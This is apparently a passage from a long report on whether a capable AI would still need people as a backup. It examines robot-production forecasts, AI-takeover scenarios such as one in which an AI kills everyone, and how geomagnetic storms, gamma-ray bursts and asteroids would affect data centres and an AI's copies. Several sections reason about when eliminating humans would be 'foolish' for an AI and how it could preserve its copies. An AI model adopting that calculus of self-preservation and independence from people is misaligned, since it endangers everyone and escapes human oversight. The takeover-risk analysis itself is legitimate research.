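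This is closer to emergency repair than the car-part trial, because the model had little practice and then faced unfamiliar surroundings. But a simulated robot doesn't have to cope with worn joints, dust or a shortage of charged batteries, and the tasks were ordinary ones rather than repairs to a wrecked substation. Success rates also don't measure the robots' dependence on data centres, where large language models usually run. A disaster that shut these down would leave the robots with nothing to control them. An AI that relied on such robots for repairs would need to give them controllers that could work without data centres.

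These figures will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into an index based on a system's odds of beating an older robot model called π0. The top score rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. On five long-running benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the same three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But if the recent pace continued, the best system could complete 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test of real robots by late 2027. Three months is a short period from which to project a year ahead, but arguments based on what robots can't do now will probably need revising soon.

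### When AI might manage alone

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that stories about human extinction spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the extinction itself in two or three vague paragraphs. The main example used by Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, is *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which an AI kills everyone in 2030, when people are in the way of its expanding factories. Kaveh replies that nobody, however clever, can duplicate the world's supply chains overnight, and that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. The better player reliably wins at chess, but cleverness doesn't remove the friction and shortages of the physical world.

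In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate how long the building would take. Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a shortage of workers limits growth, because a new factory needs people to staff it. If robots did all the work, the economy could manufacture its own workers and use its output to build more mines, factories and robots. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, and calculates that its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation assumes no new technology. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so higher mineral prices would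 hardly slow growth.

That rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double even with AGI, and electricity generation to take about four. So if AGI arrived tomorrow, the electricity supply would first double around the end of 2030. Binder's figures therefore support Kaveh's doubts about 2030 but undermine the suggestion that material bottlenecks would be permanent.

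An economy can also grow fast without becoming self-sufficient. Binder considers a case in which people still have to do one task in every 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. But that larger economy would still stop if those people died. Lee expects companies to follow a similar pattern, automating 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hiring someone for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. An AI could therefore control enormous industries and still be at the first stage.

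Somebody also has to make the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing because they couldn't do much useful work. The main bottleneck is the precision gearing that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but that could grow. If robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Building 30 million robots would take ten years at 3 million a year, or three years at 10 million. It could take less time, because production would probably keep rising, and fewer robots might be needed since they can work through the night. The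 estimate also leaves out robots building robots.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, puts his median at 50 years, and allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of the disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects their bodies are nearly good enough but they lack the intelligence to use them. Lee thinks their hands are still crude and, more importantly, that they break down too often. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. Lee has also seen promising machines spread slowly before. Six years ago he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't.

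The new benchmark results favour Cotra on the question of intelligence. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specially for robots, so better software is clearly achieving a lot. Lee's main worry is whether a robot will still work after a year in a mine, which benchmarks of this kind don't test. Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on humanoids alone, because she thinks a superintelligence might skip them and develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but says it might take decades. There is little evidence either way, because the technology doesn't exist.

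### Present dependence and permanent dependence

AI's need for people now doesn't mean it will always need them, though people in this debate often infer that it does. Lifts once needed operators and no longer do. The power stations and chip fabs described above show that an AI would be foolish to kill everyone today, but not that it would still be foolish in 2080. Kaveh's title conflates the short term with the long term by moving from "by 2030" to "probably ever". The difficulty of hauling material around the world is a good reason to expect AI's independence from people to be delayed, but not prevented.

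To show that an AI would always need people, someone would have to identify work that machines could never do at an acceptable cost. Lee makes the most specific suggestion, that human hands may keep an advantage at some tasks because they are made of living cells that repair themselves, which engineers don't know how to manufacture. He isn't sure, and thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way around this. If he is wrong about hands, an AI will eventually have no everyday use for people. The backup argument will then depend on identifying a disaster that machines could not recover from alone, even if they could mine, build and repair everything for themselves.

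## Estimate what a geomagnetic storm would destroy

A. Nobody's list of disasters that might disable computers and robots everywhere while leaving people unharmed begins with a severe solar flare. The real hazard is a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field by material thrown out by the Sun. A storm in 1989 blacked out Québec, and a worse one could leave millions of people without electricity for weeks. But on the ground, these storms cause damage through conductors hundreds of kilometres long, and they have almost no effect on a computer that isn't connected to one.

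### From the Sun to the transformer

A solar flare is a flash of light and X-rays that reaches Earth in eight minutes and can interrupt radio. The danger to power grids comes from a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of electrically charged gas that often leaves the Sun at about the same time. According to *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (Rivers, Gajewski and Denkenberger, 2024), such a cloud has a mass of about ten billion tonnes and travels at more than 1,000 km a second. At 1,000 km a second, it would reach Earth in about 42 hours. The fastest clouds take much less time. In *It Came From Outer Space!*, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf (2021) expects a warning of around 13 hours or more.

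For most of that time, forecasters don't know how bad the storm will be. Much more energy gets through if the cloud's magnetic field points south than if it points north, because a southward field can join with Earth's. Forecasters can't measure the direction reliably until the cloud passes spacecraft about 1.5 million km from Earth, usually less than an hour before it arrives. The machine-learning system in Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) predicts where damage is likely 30 to 60 minutes ahead. Grid operators therefore have many hours to prepare, but very little of that time is left once they know the storm is severe.

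The energy drives strong, fluctuating electric currents high in the atmosphere. These make the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate too, which produces an electric field in the ground. The electric field is strongest over rock that conducts electricity poorly, so two nearby places can have very different fields. *Mapping a Carrington storm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the great storm of 1859 came again, the field would peak at about 30 volts per kilometre at one site in Virginia and only 0.05 at another.

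The voltage induced in a power line grows with the line's length. For a straight line of length L in a uniform electric field E, the voltage is E × L × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the line and the field. A 200 km line parallel to a field of 5 volts per km picks up 1,000 volts. The line connects to the ground through a transformer at each end, so current can flow along the wires and return through the earth. If the whole circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, 1,000 volts drives 200 amperes through it.

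This example is close to the worst case in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024), in which the storm induces about 1,100 volts on the most exposed US lines. It is much more severe than the 1989 storm in Québec, where the field reached 1.7 volts per km, according to *Geoelectric hazard maps for the continental United States*. A field of that strength would have driven 68 amperes through the same line.

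The extra current disrupts the transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again for customers. A transformer depends on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second and magnetises an iron core one way and then the other. The storm's current changes so slowly that it is almost a direct current, and it pushes the magnetism in one direction. The core then saturates during half of each cycle, meaning it can hold hardly any more magnetism. As a result, the transformer draws far more current from the grid than usual, distorts the supply and starts to heat up.

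If many transformers saturate at once, the voltage across the grid can fall so far that safety switches disconnect one part after another. This voltage collapse can black out a region in minutes. Most of the equipment survives, so engineers can usually restart the grid within hours or days.

Overheating does more lasting damage. Rivers and colleagues estimate a transformer's hottest temperature as

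T = R × (1 − e^(−t/τ)) + 90 °C,

where R is the temperature rise that the current would eventually cause, t is how long it flows, τ is a measure of how slowly the metal warms, and 90 °C is the assumed temperature of the oil around it. Suppose R is 100 °C and τ is ten minutes. After one minute the metal has reached only about 100 °C, but after half an hour it is at 185 °C. A brief surge may therefore do little harm, while a weaker current that lasts can ruin the insulation, especially in an old transformer. A grid that collapses early may even save its transformers, because most of this heating stops when the alternating current does.

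### Machines that a storm would spare

A field of 5 volts per km would put 0.0015 volts across a circuit board 30 cm long, far too little to harm a chip that runs on about one volt. The processors, disks and robots in a building disconnected from the grid would therefore survive. A data centre that was still connected might receive a badly distorted supply, but its protective equipment should switch it to batteries.

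Optical fibre is safe too, because it carries light through glass. But a cable across an ocean needs repeaters to boost the signal, which draw power from a conductor running the length of the cable. Cerf warns that a storm could severely damage the repeaters, though he doesn't estimate how many would fail. If most did, an AI spread over several continents would lose many of its fastest links and might have to work as separate regional groups until ships repaired the cables. Each group could still run on local power.

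Satellites are more exposed. A storm heats the upper atmosphere, making it expand and slow satellites in low orbits. Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost 38 of 49 Starlink satellites this way after a launch in 2022. Radiation can also damage satellites' electronics. Space4Peace's *The next Carrington-level solar superstorm could wipe out ‘all our satellites’* reports simulations in which a storm on the scale of 1859 threatens every satellite, so moving an AI's computers into orbit would put them at greater risk from storms.

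A geomagnetic storm, though often confused with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, lacks that pulse's fast component. When a weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules, which can produce a field of about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground within a few billionths of a second. That is ten million times as strong as the storm field in the example, and even short cables can pick up enough voltage from it to destroy the electronics attached to them.

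A slower part of the nuclear pulse resembles a solar storm and threatens the grid in the same way, which helps explain why the two are confused. EC&M's *Geoelectric Hazard Map Exposes Potential Vulnerability to Power Grid* (2020) describes a government map of storm voltages that helped carry out a presidential order on electromagnetic pulses. A. Nobody's scenario, in which circuits burn out everywhere and only people can still work, fits a nuclear pulse much better than a solar storm. But a nuclear pulse is not a natural hazard. An AI that feared one would have to consider both that people could repair the damage and that people build the weapons.

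### The storms of 1859, 1989 and 2024

In late August and early September 1859, people saw auroras even in the tropics. Telegraph lines failed across Europe and North America, some wires caught fire, and operators reported electric shocks. This was the Carrington Event, named after the astronomer who saw the solar flare that preceded it. No power grids existed then, and telegraph operators could use most lines again once the storm's currents had died down. The event is evidence of how strong a storm can be, but not of how a modern grid would cope.

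The storm of March 1989 is a better guide. Québec's 21,000-megawatt grid collapsed in under 90 seconds and stayed down for nine hours, according to Tau Beta Pi, an American engineering honour society. Oughton and colleagues cite a repair bill of 13.2 million US dollars, about half for direct damage to equipment. The safety switches that caused the blackout had protected most of the transformers, so power returned the same day.

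In May 2024 a storm again brought auroras to unusually low latitudes. It disrupted satellite navigation until it passed, and US farmers lost around 500 million dollars because their machinery relied on those signals, but it caused no blackout like Québec's. Elvidge and Themens estimate in *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* that a storm this strong should occur about once in 12.5 years, and one that lasts as long only once in 41 years. Oughton and colleagues reconstructed the electric field in the ground and found that it reached about 12 volts per km in isolated places, several times the field that preceded the Québec blackout. A high peak at one site is evidently not enough to bring down a grid, because the current has to be large in many transformers at once. Operators in 2024 also had better warning and had learned from the 1989 blackout.

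Love and colleagues expect a storm like that of 1859 to produce ground fields about 55% stronger than in 1989, and above 5 volts per km in many parts of the eastern and midwestern United States. An earlier paper, *Mapping a magnetic superstorm* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2022), found that the hazard maps used by power companies showed far less local variation than the fields of 1989 had. A company that relied on such a map might protect the wrong substations.

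### What a worse storm would do to a modern grid

Oughton and colleagues modeled the whole US high-voltage grid in a study whose final version appeared in *AGU Advances* in September 2026. The grid's real layout is confidential, so they built the model from public maps, with 10,464 substations and 16,256 lines. They used magnetic records from 1985 to 2024 to estimate the strongest electric field in the ground that each place should expect once in 100, 150, 200 or 250 years. The highest 250-year estimate was about 32 volts per km.

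The team then calculated the current through each substation and the chance that it would disable a transformer. They repeated this many times with different assumptions about the transformers' type, age and connection to the ground. Finally, they assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation to estimate who would lose power. The danger was greatest in the Upper Midwest, including Wisconsin and Minnesota, and along parts of the north-eastern coast.

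According to the published results, as summarised in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, a 100-year storm would cut off power to 3.5 million people. A 250-year storm would cut off power to up to 5 million people (about 1.5% of the US population) and more than 135,000 businesses, and would cost $1.81 billion a day.

Oughton and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because they counted only overheated transformers. They left out voltage collapse, which caused the Québec blackout, and the spread of failures across the grid. However, some of their other assumptions may overstate the damage. They assume that every site experiences its own worst field at the same moment and that operators do nothing to reroute power away from the transformers in danger.

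The model also did poorly when the team compared it with currents that a power company in Tennessee measured during the storm of May 2024. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, its scores ranged from −15.86 at the worst site to 0.48 at the best. It predicted slow changes, which matter most for heating, better than rapid ones. Errors at individual sites may partly cancel in a national total, but no recent storm has been severe enough to test that total.

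The study doesn't estimate how long the power would be off. Oughton told CNN that it could be "from hours to days to weeks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). The length of the outage depends mostly on spare transformers. According to the study, replacing a damaged transformer takes from days to more than a year. If a spare is at the substation, engineers may need only days or weeks to install it. Otherwise a factory has to build a new one, and a storm that destroyed many at once would lengthen the wait.

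Earlier estimates were more alarming. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021) describes an assessment in which a storm as large as the one in 1859 leaves 20 to 40 million people without power for between 16 days and one to two years. That assessment also left out grid instability, so its figures differ from the 2026 ones because of other assumptions, including which transformers would fail. The US National Research Council once suggested repairs could take a decade. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2025) now describes disruptions lasting "days or weeks" as the worst case, although Jeffrey Love, who works there, says an intense storm could be far more hazardous than the power industry is prepared for.

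Rivers and colleagues, who work for a non-profit organisation that studies threats to the food supply, considered a much rarer storm, of a strength expected once in 10,000 years. They assumed that each region had enough spares to replace a third of its transformers, and that a region losing more than that would be without power for months or years. They estimated that this would happen to about 1% of people in Europe and North America. Peer reviewers found serious faults in the paper, and the team accepts that its figures for particular regions could be wrong by orders of magnitude. They still don't think that corrections would make a storm a likely cause of a worldwide food crisis. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence about any one country, but it suggests that even an extreme storm would not come close to disabling every grid.

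### Whether the worst case is understated

Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* that the apparent limit on Earth's response to the solar wind, the stream of charged gas from the Sun, is a statistical illusion. Many physicists have believed that this response levels off when the wind becomes very strong. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in July 2026.

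The spacecraft that measure the solar wind are about 1.5 million km from Earth, and the wind changes on the way, so their readings are an uncertain guide to what arrives. The highest readings are more likely to be too high than too low, just as a faulty thermometer's record temperature is probably an overestimate. The team argues that Earth therefore appears to respond weakly to an extreme wind when it has really responded normally to a more moderate one. They estimated the error in the readings from measurements taken closer to Earth and corrected for it. After the correction, magnetic activity near the poles rose in proportion to the wind's electric field up to 15 millivolts per metre, above which there are too few data. Extending the line to 25 gives a response about twice as large as the old curve does. NASA, where Sivadas works, announced that the result could mean there is "no limit"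 to the effects of solar storms.

Love, Rigler and colleagues (2026), in *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms*, published the same month, disagree about the levelling off. They measured storms by the Dst index, which records in nanoteslas how much a storm weakens the magnetic field near the equator. In their data the response rises less than proportionally with the wind, and they reject a straight line with confidence. But they find that a storm like that of 1859 needs a weaker solar wind than several earlier estimates implied, so such storms may be more frequent than people thought. Their central estimate for the wind's electric field in that case is 95 millivolts per metre, far above 15, where the data from Sivadas and colleagues end.

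The two teams studied different currents, and measurement error could explain part of the bend that Love and colleagues found. Sarah Vines, a space scientist, told Physics Today that the older physical explanations for a ceiling may still be partly right. If Sivadas is right, forecasters should expect more damage from a given eruption. The result wouldn't raise estimates of how strong the 1859 and 1989 storms were, though, because those estimates come from magnetic records on the ground.

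Estimates of the strongest possible storm differ widely. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) uses data from 1957 to 2014 to calculate an upper limit of about 851 nanoteslas and concludes that the 1859 storm may have been the worst case. Love and colleagues put storms of the 1859 class at 964 nanoteslas, which is over that limit. Cliver and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme solar events*, cite another calculation with a limit of around 2,000 nanoteslas. A planner shouldn't assume that the 1859 storm was the strongest possible.

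### How often such storms come

Only one storm of the 1859 class has struck since people began keeping good magnetic records, so researchers have to estimate how often such storms occur by extrapolating from weaker ones. Sandra Chapman and colleagues at the University of Warwick analysed records from Britain and Australia covering 14 solar cycles, or about 150 years. They estimated a 0.7% chance of an 1859-class storm each year and a 4% chance of a severe but weaker one, EarthSky reported in 2020. If each year is independent, the 0.7% chance amounts to about 7% over a decade and 50% over a century.

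A more famous estimate, published by the physicist Peter Riley in 2012, gives a 12% chance per decade of a storm like that of 1859. David Roodman examined it for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and his own calculation gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 11.6%. Such estimates depend heavily on the curve used to extrapolate. *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (Riley and Love, 2017) compares a power law with a lognormal distribution. Both can fit ordinary storms fairly well, but a power law makes very large ones much more likely. A reasonable working range for an 1859-like storm is 0.5% to 1% a year, though the true figure could easily be lower.

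Tree rings contain evidence of other extreme solar events. When energetic particles from the Sun hit the atmosphere, they create radioactive carbon, which trees absorb. Rings from the year 774 and wood about 14,300 years old both show a sudden jump in this carbon. The particle bursts that caused these jumps were far larger than any that scientists have measured directly.

However, particle bursts and geomagnetic storms are different events, and one can evidently happen without the other. The great storm of 1859 left no trace in the carbon record comparable to that of 774, and nobody recorded the magnetic field in 774, so we don't know whether a storm came with that burst. A repeat of 774 would be very dangerous for satellites. On the ground, where the atmosphere provides some shielding, it would probably cause more memory errors in computers, though a restart could clear most of them. Its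 effect on power grids would depend on whether a strong magnetic cloud came with it.

In one large sample of stars similar to the Sun, flares at least ten times as energetic as the one in 1859 occurred about once a century on each star. If the Sun flares as often, most of these flares must send few particles towards Earth, because tree rings show only a handful of extreme events in more than 14,000 years. Alternatively, the Sun may be quieter than the stars in the sample. Either way, a flare's brightness does not reliably predict the current it would cause in a power line.

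### What this means for data centres

An AI's exposure depends on where its computers are. Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres, and it shares an interconnected grid with the vulnerable north-eastern coast and Upper Midwest. According to Slashdot's summary of the CNN report, a voltage problem in Maine could spread to Washington, DC, if operators failed to isolate it. Texas has a mostly separate grid, so its data centres might stay on. Sites nearer the equator would usually face weaker fields, though local rock can make the fields stronger.

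When grid power fails, batteries keep a data centre running for the few minutes its diesel generators need to start. The tanks commonly hold enough fuel for a day or two, which is several times the length of an outage like Québec's. After a few days, the site would depend on tanker deliveries, but refineries, fuel depots and telephone networks also need electricity, and hospitals and waterworks would compete for the same diesel. Some new AI sites have their own gas-fired power stations and could run without the grid for as long as the gas kept flowing. Oughton and colleagues leave backup power out of their model, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many data centres would shut down in a severe storm.

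A data centre that loses power stops running its AI but keeps the model, because disks hold their contents without electricity. Unpowered chips don't wear out either. If a damaged transformer took a year to replace, the site would lose a year of work and then restart. An AI with copies elsewhere could keep running during the outage, with less computing power. It could also use the hours of warning before the storm to move urgent jobs to safer regions and shut down exposed sites in an orderly way.

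For a rough estimate, suppose the chance of a storm on the scale of 1859 is 0.7% to 1% a year, and that such a storm has a 10% to 50% chance of leaving at least a million people without power for several weeks. The second range is a judgement, because the published studies disagree so much about transformer damage. The yearly chance of a long regional outage is then 0.07% to 0.5%, or about 7% to 39% over a century. That is high enough to be a serious concern for a company or an AI with a single large site in a vulnerable region.

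Permanent loss of every copy is far less likely. The storm would have to black out data centres on every continent and keep them dark until all the disks had decayed, or cause a social collapse with the same result. In Rivers and colleagues' model, even a storm of a size expected once in 10,000 years causes long outages for only about one person in a hundred. If the true figure were fifty times higher, half the population would still avoid long outages, and the computers in the dark regions would be intact. No study has calculated the chance that a storm would destroy every copy of a widely distributed AI, but below one in a million a year seems a fair guess.

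The repair version of the backup argument is stronger here than the rebuilding or evolution versions, because someone would have to replace the transformers, and at present that means people. A self-sufficient AI could send repair robots instead. The robots, like everything else not attached to a long conductor, would survive the storm, and they could start work as soon as a local generator had charged their batteries.

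## Compare what gamma-ray bursts and asteroid impacts do to machines and to life

The backup argument depends on disasters that destroy machines but spare people. A geomagnetic storm can damage power grids without harming people, but it doesn't harm chips or robots either. Gamma-ray bursts and asteroid impacts are far more violent, but a nearby burst would mostly harm living things outdoors, and a large impact would do much of its harm by stopping photosynthesis, which machines don't need.

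### How a burst thins the ozone layer

A gamma-ray burst is a narrow beam, so it can harm a planet only if it points at it. Bursts longer than two seconds usually come from the collapse of a massive star, and shorter ones from the merger of two neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars. Instruments record more than one burst a day on average, nearly all in galaxies much too far away to do damage.

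The damage depends mainly on the fluence, the energy that falls on each square metre. If a burst has energy E, calculated as though it shone equally in every direction, the fluence at distance d is

F = E / (4πd²).

*Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* (Thomas, Melott and colleagues, 2005) simulated a burst of 5 × 10⁴⁵ joules about 6,500 light-years away, and estimated that a burst pointing at Earth had probably come that close once in the past billion years. Such a burst would deliver about 100 kilojoules per square metre to the top of the atmosphere, as much as sunlight delivers there in about 75 seconds. That would change the chemistry of the air but wouldn't set anything on fire.

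The gamma rays break up nitrogen molecules in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. The loose nitrogen atoms react with oxygen to make nitric oxide (NO), which then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide is still there after the reactions, so one molecule can destroy many molecules of ozone. It stays in the stratosphere for years, until the air sinks and rain washes the nitrogen out as nitric acid.

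In the simulation, ozone fell by up to 38% globally and by up to 74% in the worst places. Global ozone stayed at least 10% below normal for five to seven years and took 10 to 12 years to recover fully. Ozone normally absorbs about 90% of the Sun's UVB, the ultraviolet light that does the most damage to DNA. With less ozone, DNA damage at the surface peaked at 16 times the normal global average, and experiments suggest that marine microorganisms die in large numbers at around twice that average. Brown nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) also blocked a few percent of sunlight, mainly near the poles, which might cool the climate. The nitric acid rain would stress some living things and later fertilise land plants.

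Thomas and colleagues found that a gamma-ray burst delivering ten times as much energy destroyed only about twice as much ozone, as the loss grew roughly as the fluence (energy per unit area) to the power 0.3. For a burst over the equator in March, the global loss was about 16% at 10 kilojoules per square metre, 36% at 100 and 65% at 1,000, though they warn that their model is unreliable at the highest level.

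In the 2005 study, 100 kilojoules per square metre removes 91% of the ozone at one altitude, 32 km, a month after the burst. The effect at the ground depends on the loss in the whole column of air, which is the 38%. Piran and Jimenez (2014), in *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe*, write that the same energy would remove 91% of the ozone layer, and Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy*, repeat the figure. Both later papers treat 100 kilojoules per square metre as enough to cause a mass extinction, partly because of the 91% figure, so the true threshold may be higher.

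Even the 38% may be too high. In 2024 Christoudias, Kirkby and colleagues, in *Earth's atmosphere protects the biosphere from nearby supernovae*, used a more detailed model of the atmosphere to simulate a burst of 10 kilojoules per square metre. The air absorbed most of the gamma rays above 30 km, and nitrogen oxides returned to normal within weeks. In the older model, ozone took about eight years to recover from a burst of that size. Christoudias and colleagues didn't simulate the stronger burst, so it isn't clear how much their result would lower the 38%.

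People could protect themselves with clothing, shade and night work, and ordinary greenhouse glass blocks most UVB. Food would be a bigger problem, because crops and plankton would be exposed for years. Sade and colleagues expect a mass extinction among animals that live in daylight, but many species would survive because they are active at night or live in the sea or underground, where water and soil stop ultraviolet light. The gamma rays themselves would strike only the side of the planet facing the burst, and the continents are now so spread out that no single burst could hit 90% of the land.

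### How often one comes close enough

Piran and Jimenez estimate a 50% chance that a long burst delivered at least 100 kilojoules per square metre to Earth in the past 500 million years. If such bursts arrive at random at a steady rate, the average gap between them is 500 million divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 720 million years. The chance of such a burst in the next century is then about one in seven million.

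The biggest uncertainty is whether our galaxy produces many long bursts. They mostly occur where stars contain few elements heavier than helium, and the Milky Way's stars are relatively rich in them. Piran and Jimenez therefore reduce the burst rate to a tenth, and without that reduction their 50% becomes 90%. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) concludes that, if bursts depend on these elements, they are no significant danger to the galaxy's biospheres today. But *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) considers a model in which an exceptionally bright burst seen in 2022 belonged to a group with very narrow beams. In that model, such bursts cause a mass extinction about once in 500 million years everywhere in the galaxy.

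Estimates for short bursts are even further apart. Piran and Jimenez put the chance of one at 2% over 500 million years, or about one every 25 billion years. *Could a Kilonova Kill* (2023) cites an earlier estimate of one every 300 million years, about 80 times as often.

We don't know whether a gamma-ray burst has ever caused an extinction. The usual candidate is the Late Ordovician extinction, 445 million years ago, which came with an ice age. Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2020) say in *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* that they confirm the hypothesis that a burst caused it. Their evidence is a calculation of how often bursts should strike a planet at our distance from the galaxy's centre. This can make a strike in that period plausible, but it can't show that one happened at the time of the extinction.

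### Computers on the ground and in orbit

The atmosphere shields a computer on the ground from almost all of a burst's gamma rays. The share that passes through a thickness x of material is e^(−μx), where μ measures how strongly the material absorbs them. *Long-Term Prospects* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2016) lists μ for air as 0.000085 per centimetre at a photon energy of one million electronvolts, near the top of the range in which bursts emit most of their energy. The atmosphere contains as much air as a layer 8 km thick at sea-level density, so μx is 68 and the share that reaches the ground at this energy is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

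More energetic photons penetrate further. In 2019, astronomers reported photons with around a million times as much energy in the afterglow of distant bursts. Thomas, Atri and Melott (2020), in *Gamma Ray Bursts*, added this afterglow to the earlier simulation, which raised peak ozone loss from about 40% to 44%. The afterglow also produced muons, particles that can reach the ground, but only a billionth as many as cosmic rays already produce.

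Smith and Scalo, in *Transport of Ionizing Radiation in Terrestrial-like Exoplanet Atmospheres*, found that a thick atmosphere re-emits nearly all of the absorbed energy as ultraviolet and visible light. The sky would glow for as long as the burst lasted. Even if all 100 kilojoules reached the ground as light, a data centre's roof would receive little more energy than it gets from a minute of sunlight.

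A nearby burst might also produce an electromagnetic pulse, as a nuclear weapon does, but the burst would spread its energy over seconds rather than billionths of a second, so the sudden jolt that destroys electronics should be far weaker. Research on nearby bursts is mostly about living things, so a proper calculation of the effect on power grids would be useful. Distant bursts are known to have electrical effects high above the Earth. *Evidence of an upper ionospheric electric field perturbation* describes a large change in the electric field at 500 km when a burst arrived in October 2022 from about two billion light-years away, though it did no damage on the ground.

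Satellites have no atmosphere to shield them from a gamma-ray burst. A fluence of 100 kilojoules per square metre would give silicon a dose of about 280 grays (joules per kilogram). Ordinary chips often fail at between 50 and a few hundred grays, while the toughest space hardware can take more than 1,000. Many satellites built from ordinary parts would fail, and any astronauts on the exposed side of the Earth would die, since about 5 grays is usually fatal without treatment. The Earth would shield roughly 30% of satellites at an altitude of 550 km and hardly any of those in much higher orbits. An AI that had moved its main computers into orbit, as *Advanced AI, Space, Life, Logics, Ethics* recommends, might lose most of them while people on the ground were unharmed by the initial flash. It would still have any copies it had left on the ground.

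### Cosmic rays and the limits of shelter

Burying the computers deeper may not be enough if cosmic rays follow the gamma rays. Ćirković and Vukotić describe a pulse of these fast charged particles that could last for months or years and might reach about 3 km into the Earth's crust before weakening to less than 1% of its original strength. They consider it impractical to keep a large population that deep for that long, and point out that the atmosphere can't be sheltered. Equipment in space might not be able to move behind a planet in time.

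Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge that this threat is disputed. The galaxy's magnetic field bends the paths of the most dangerous particles after about 3,000 light-years, so the burst would have to be about half as far away as the one in the 2005 simulation. Halving the distance quarters the area of the galaxy's disc from which a burst could threaten Earth, so such bursts should be about four times as rare. If the particles did arrive, computers in a deep shelter would have an advantage over people because they don't need food or air, though they would still need electricity and cooling.

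Ćirković and Vukotić propose a shield instead. A civilisation could break up an icy body from the outer solar system and hold the fragments between the Earth and the dying star. To cut the gamma rays to a tenth across a disc twice as wide as the Earth, it would need a body 25 to 34 km in radius. It would also have to know when the star would explode, which astronomers can't yet predict even for well-studied stars. An advanced AI might manage all this, but a shield that covered the Earth would protect the AI's machines as well as life, so the AI would have less need of a backup.

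Nearby supernovae, or exploding stars, are a more common source of cosmic rays. One explodes within about 300 light-years of Earth roughly once in a million years, according to Christoudias and colleagues, and could raise cosmic ray levels a hundredfold for centuries. They calculate that this would remove only about 10% of stratospheric ozone. A person in the tropics or mid-latitudes would receive about two sieverts over a lifetime. That dose would be very dangerous if received all at once, but scientists know little about its effects when spread over decades. Cosmic rays also flip bits in computer memory. A hundredfold rise would be a serious nuisance, but engineers already build memory that corrects most single errors, and they would have centuries to improve it.

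### What an asteroid does

Impacts are easier to study than bursts because small ones are common. Ćirković and Vukotić contrast cosmic explosions, which have no mild examples nearby, with impacts, which include smaller events such as the blast that flattened Siberian forest in 1908 and the one that broke windows in Chelyabinsk in 2013.

An asteroid of diameter D, density ρ and speed v has energy

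E = (π/12) × ρ × D³ × v².

An asteroid with ten times the diameter therefore has a thousand times the energy. For rock with a density of three tonnes per cubic metre, moving at 20 km a second, the formula gives 75 megatons of TNT for an asteroid 100 m across, 75,000 megatons for one 1 km across and 75 million megatons for one 10 km across. The largest nuclear weapon ever tested released about 50 megatons. On average, asteroids 100 m across hit Earth roughly every 10,000 years, those 1 km across every 500,000 years and those 10 km across every 100 million years. Each of these intervals could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

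A 100 m asteroid could destroy a city and the data centres around it. An AI with copies elsewhere would lose some computing power, and people elsewhere would carry on much as before.

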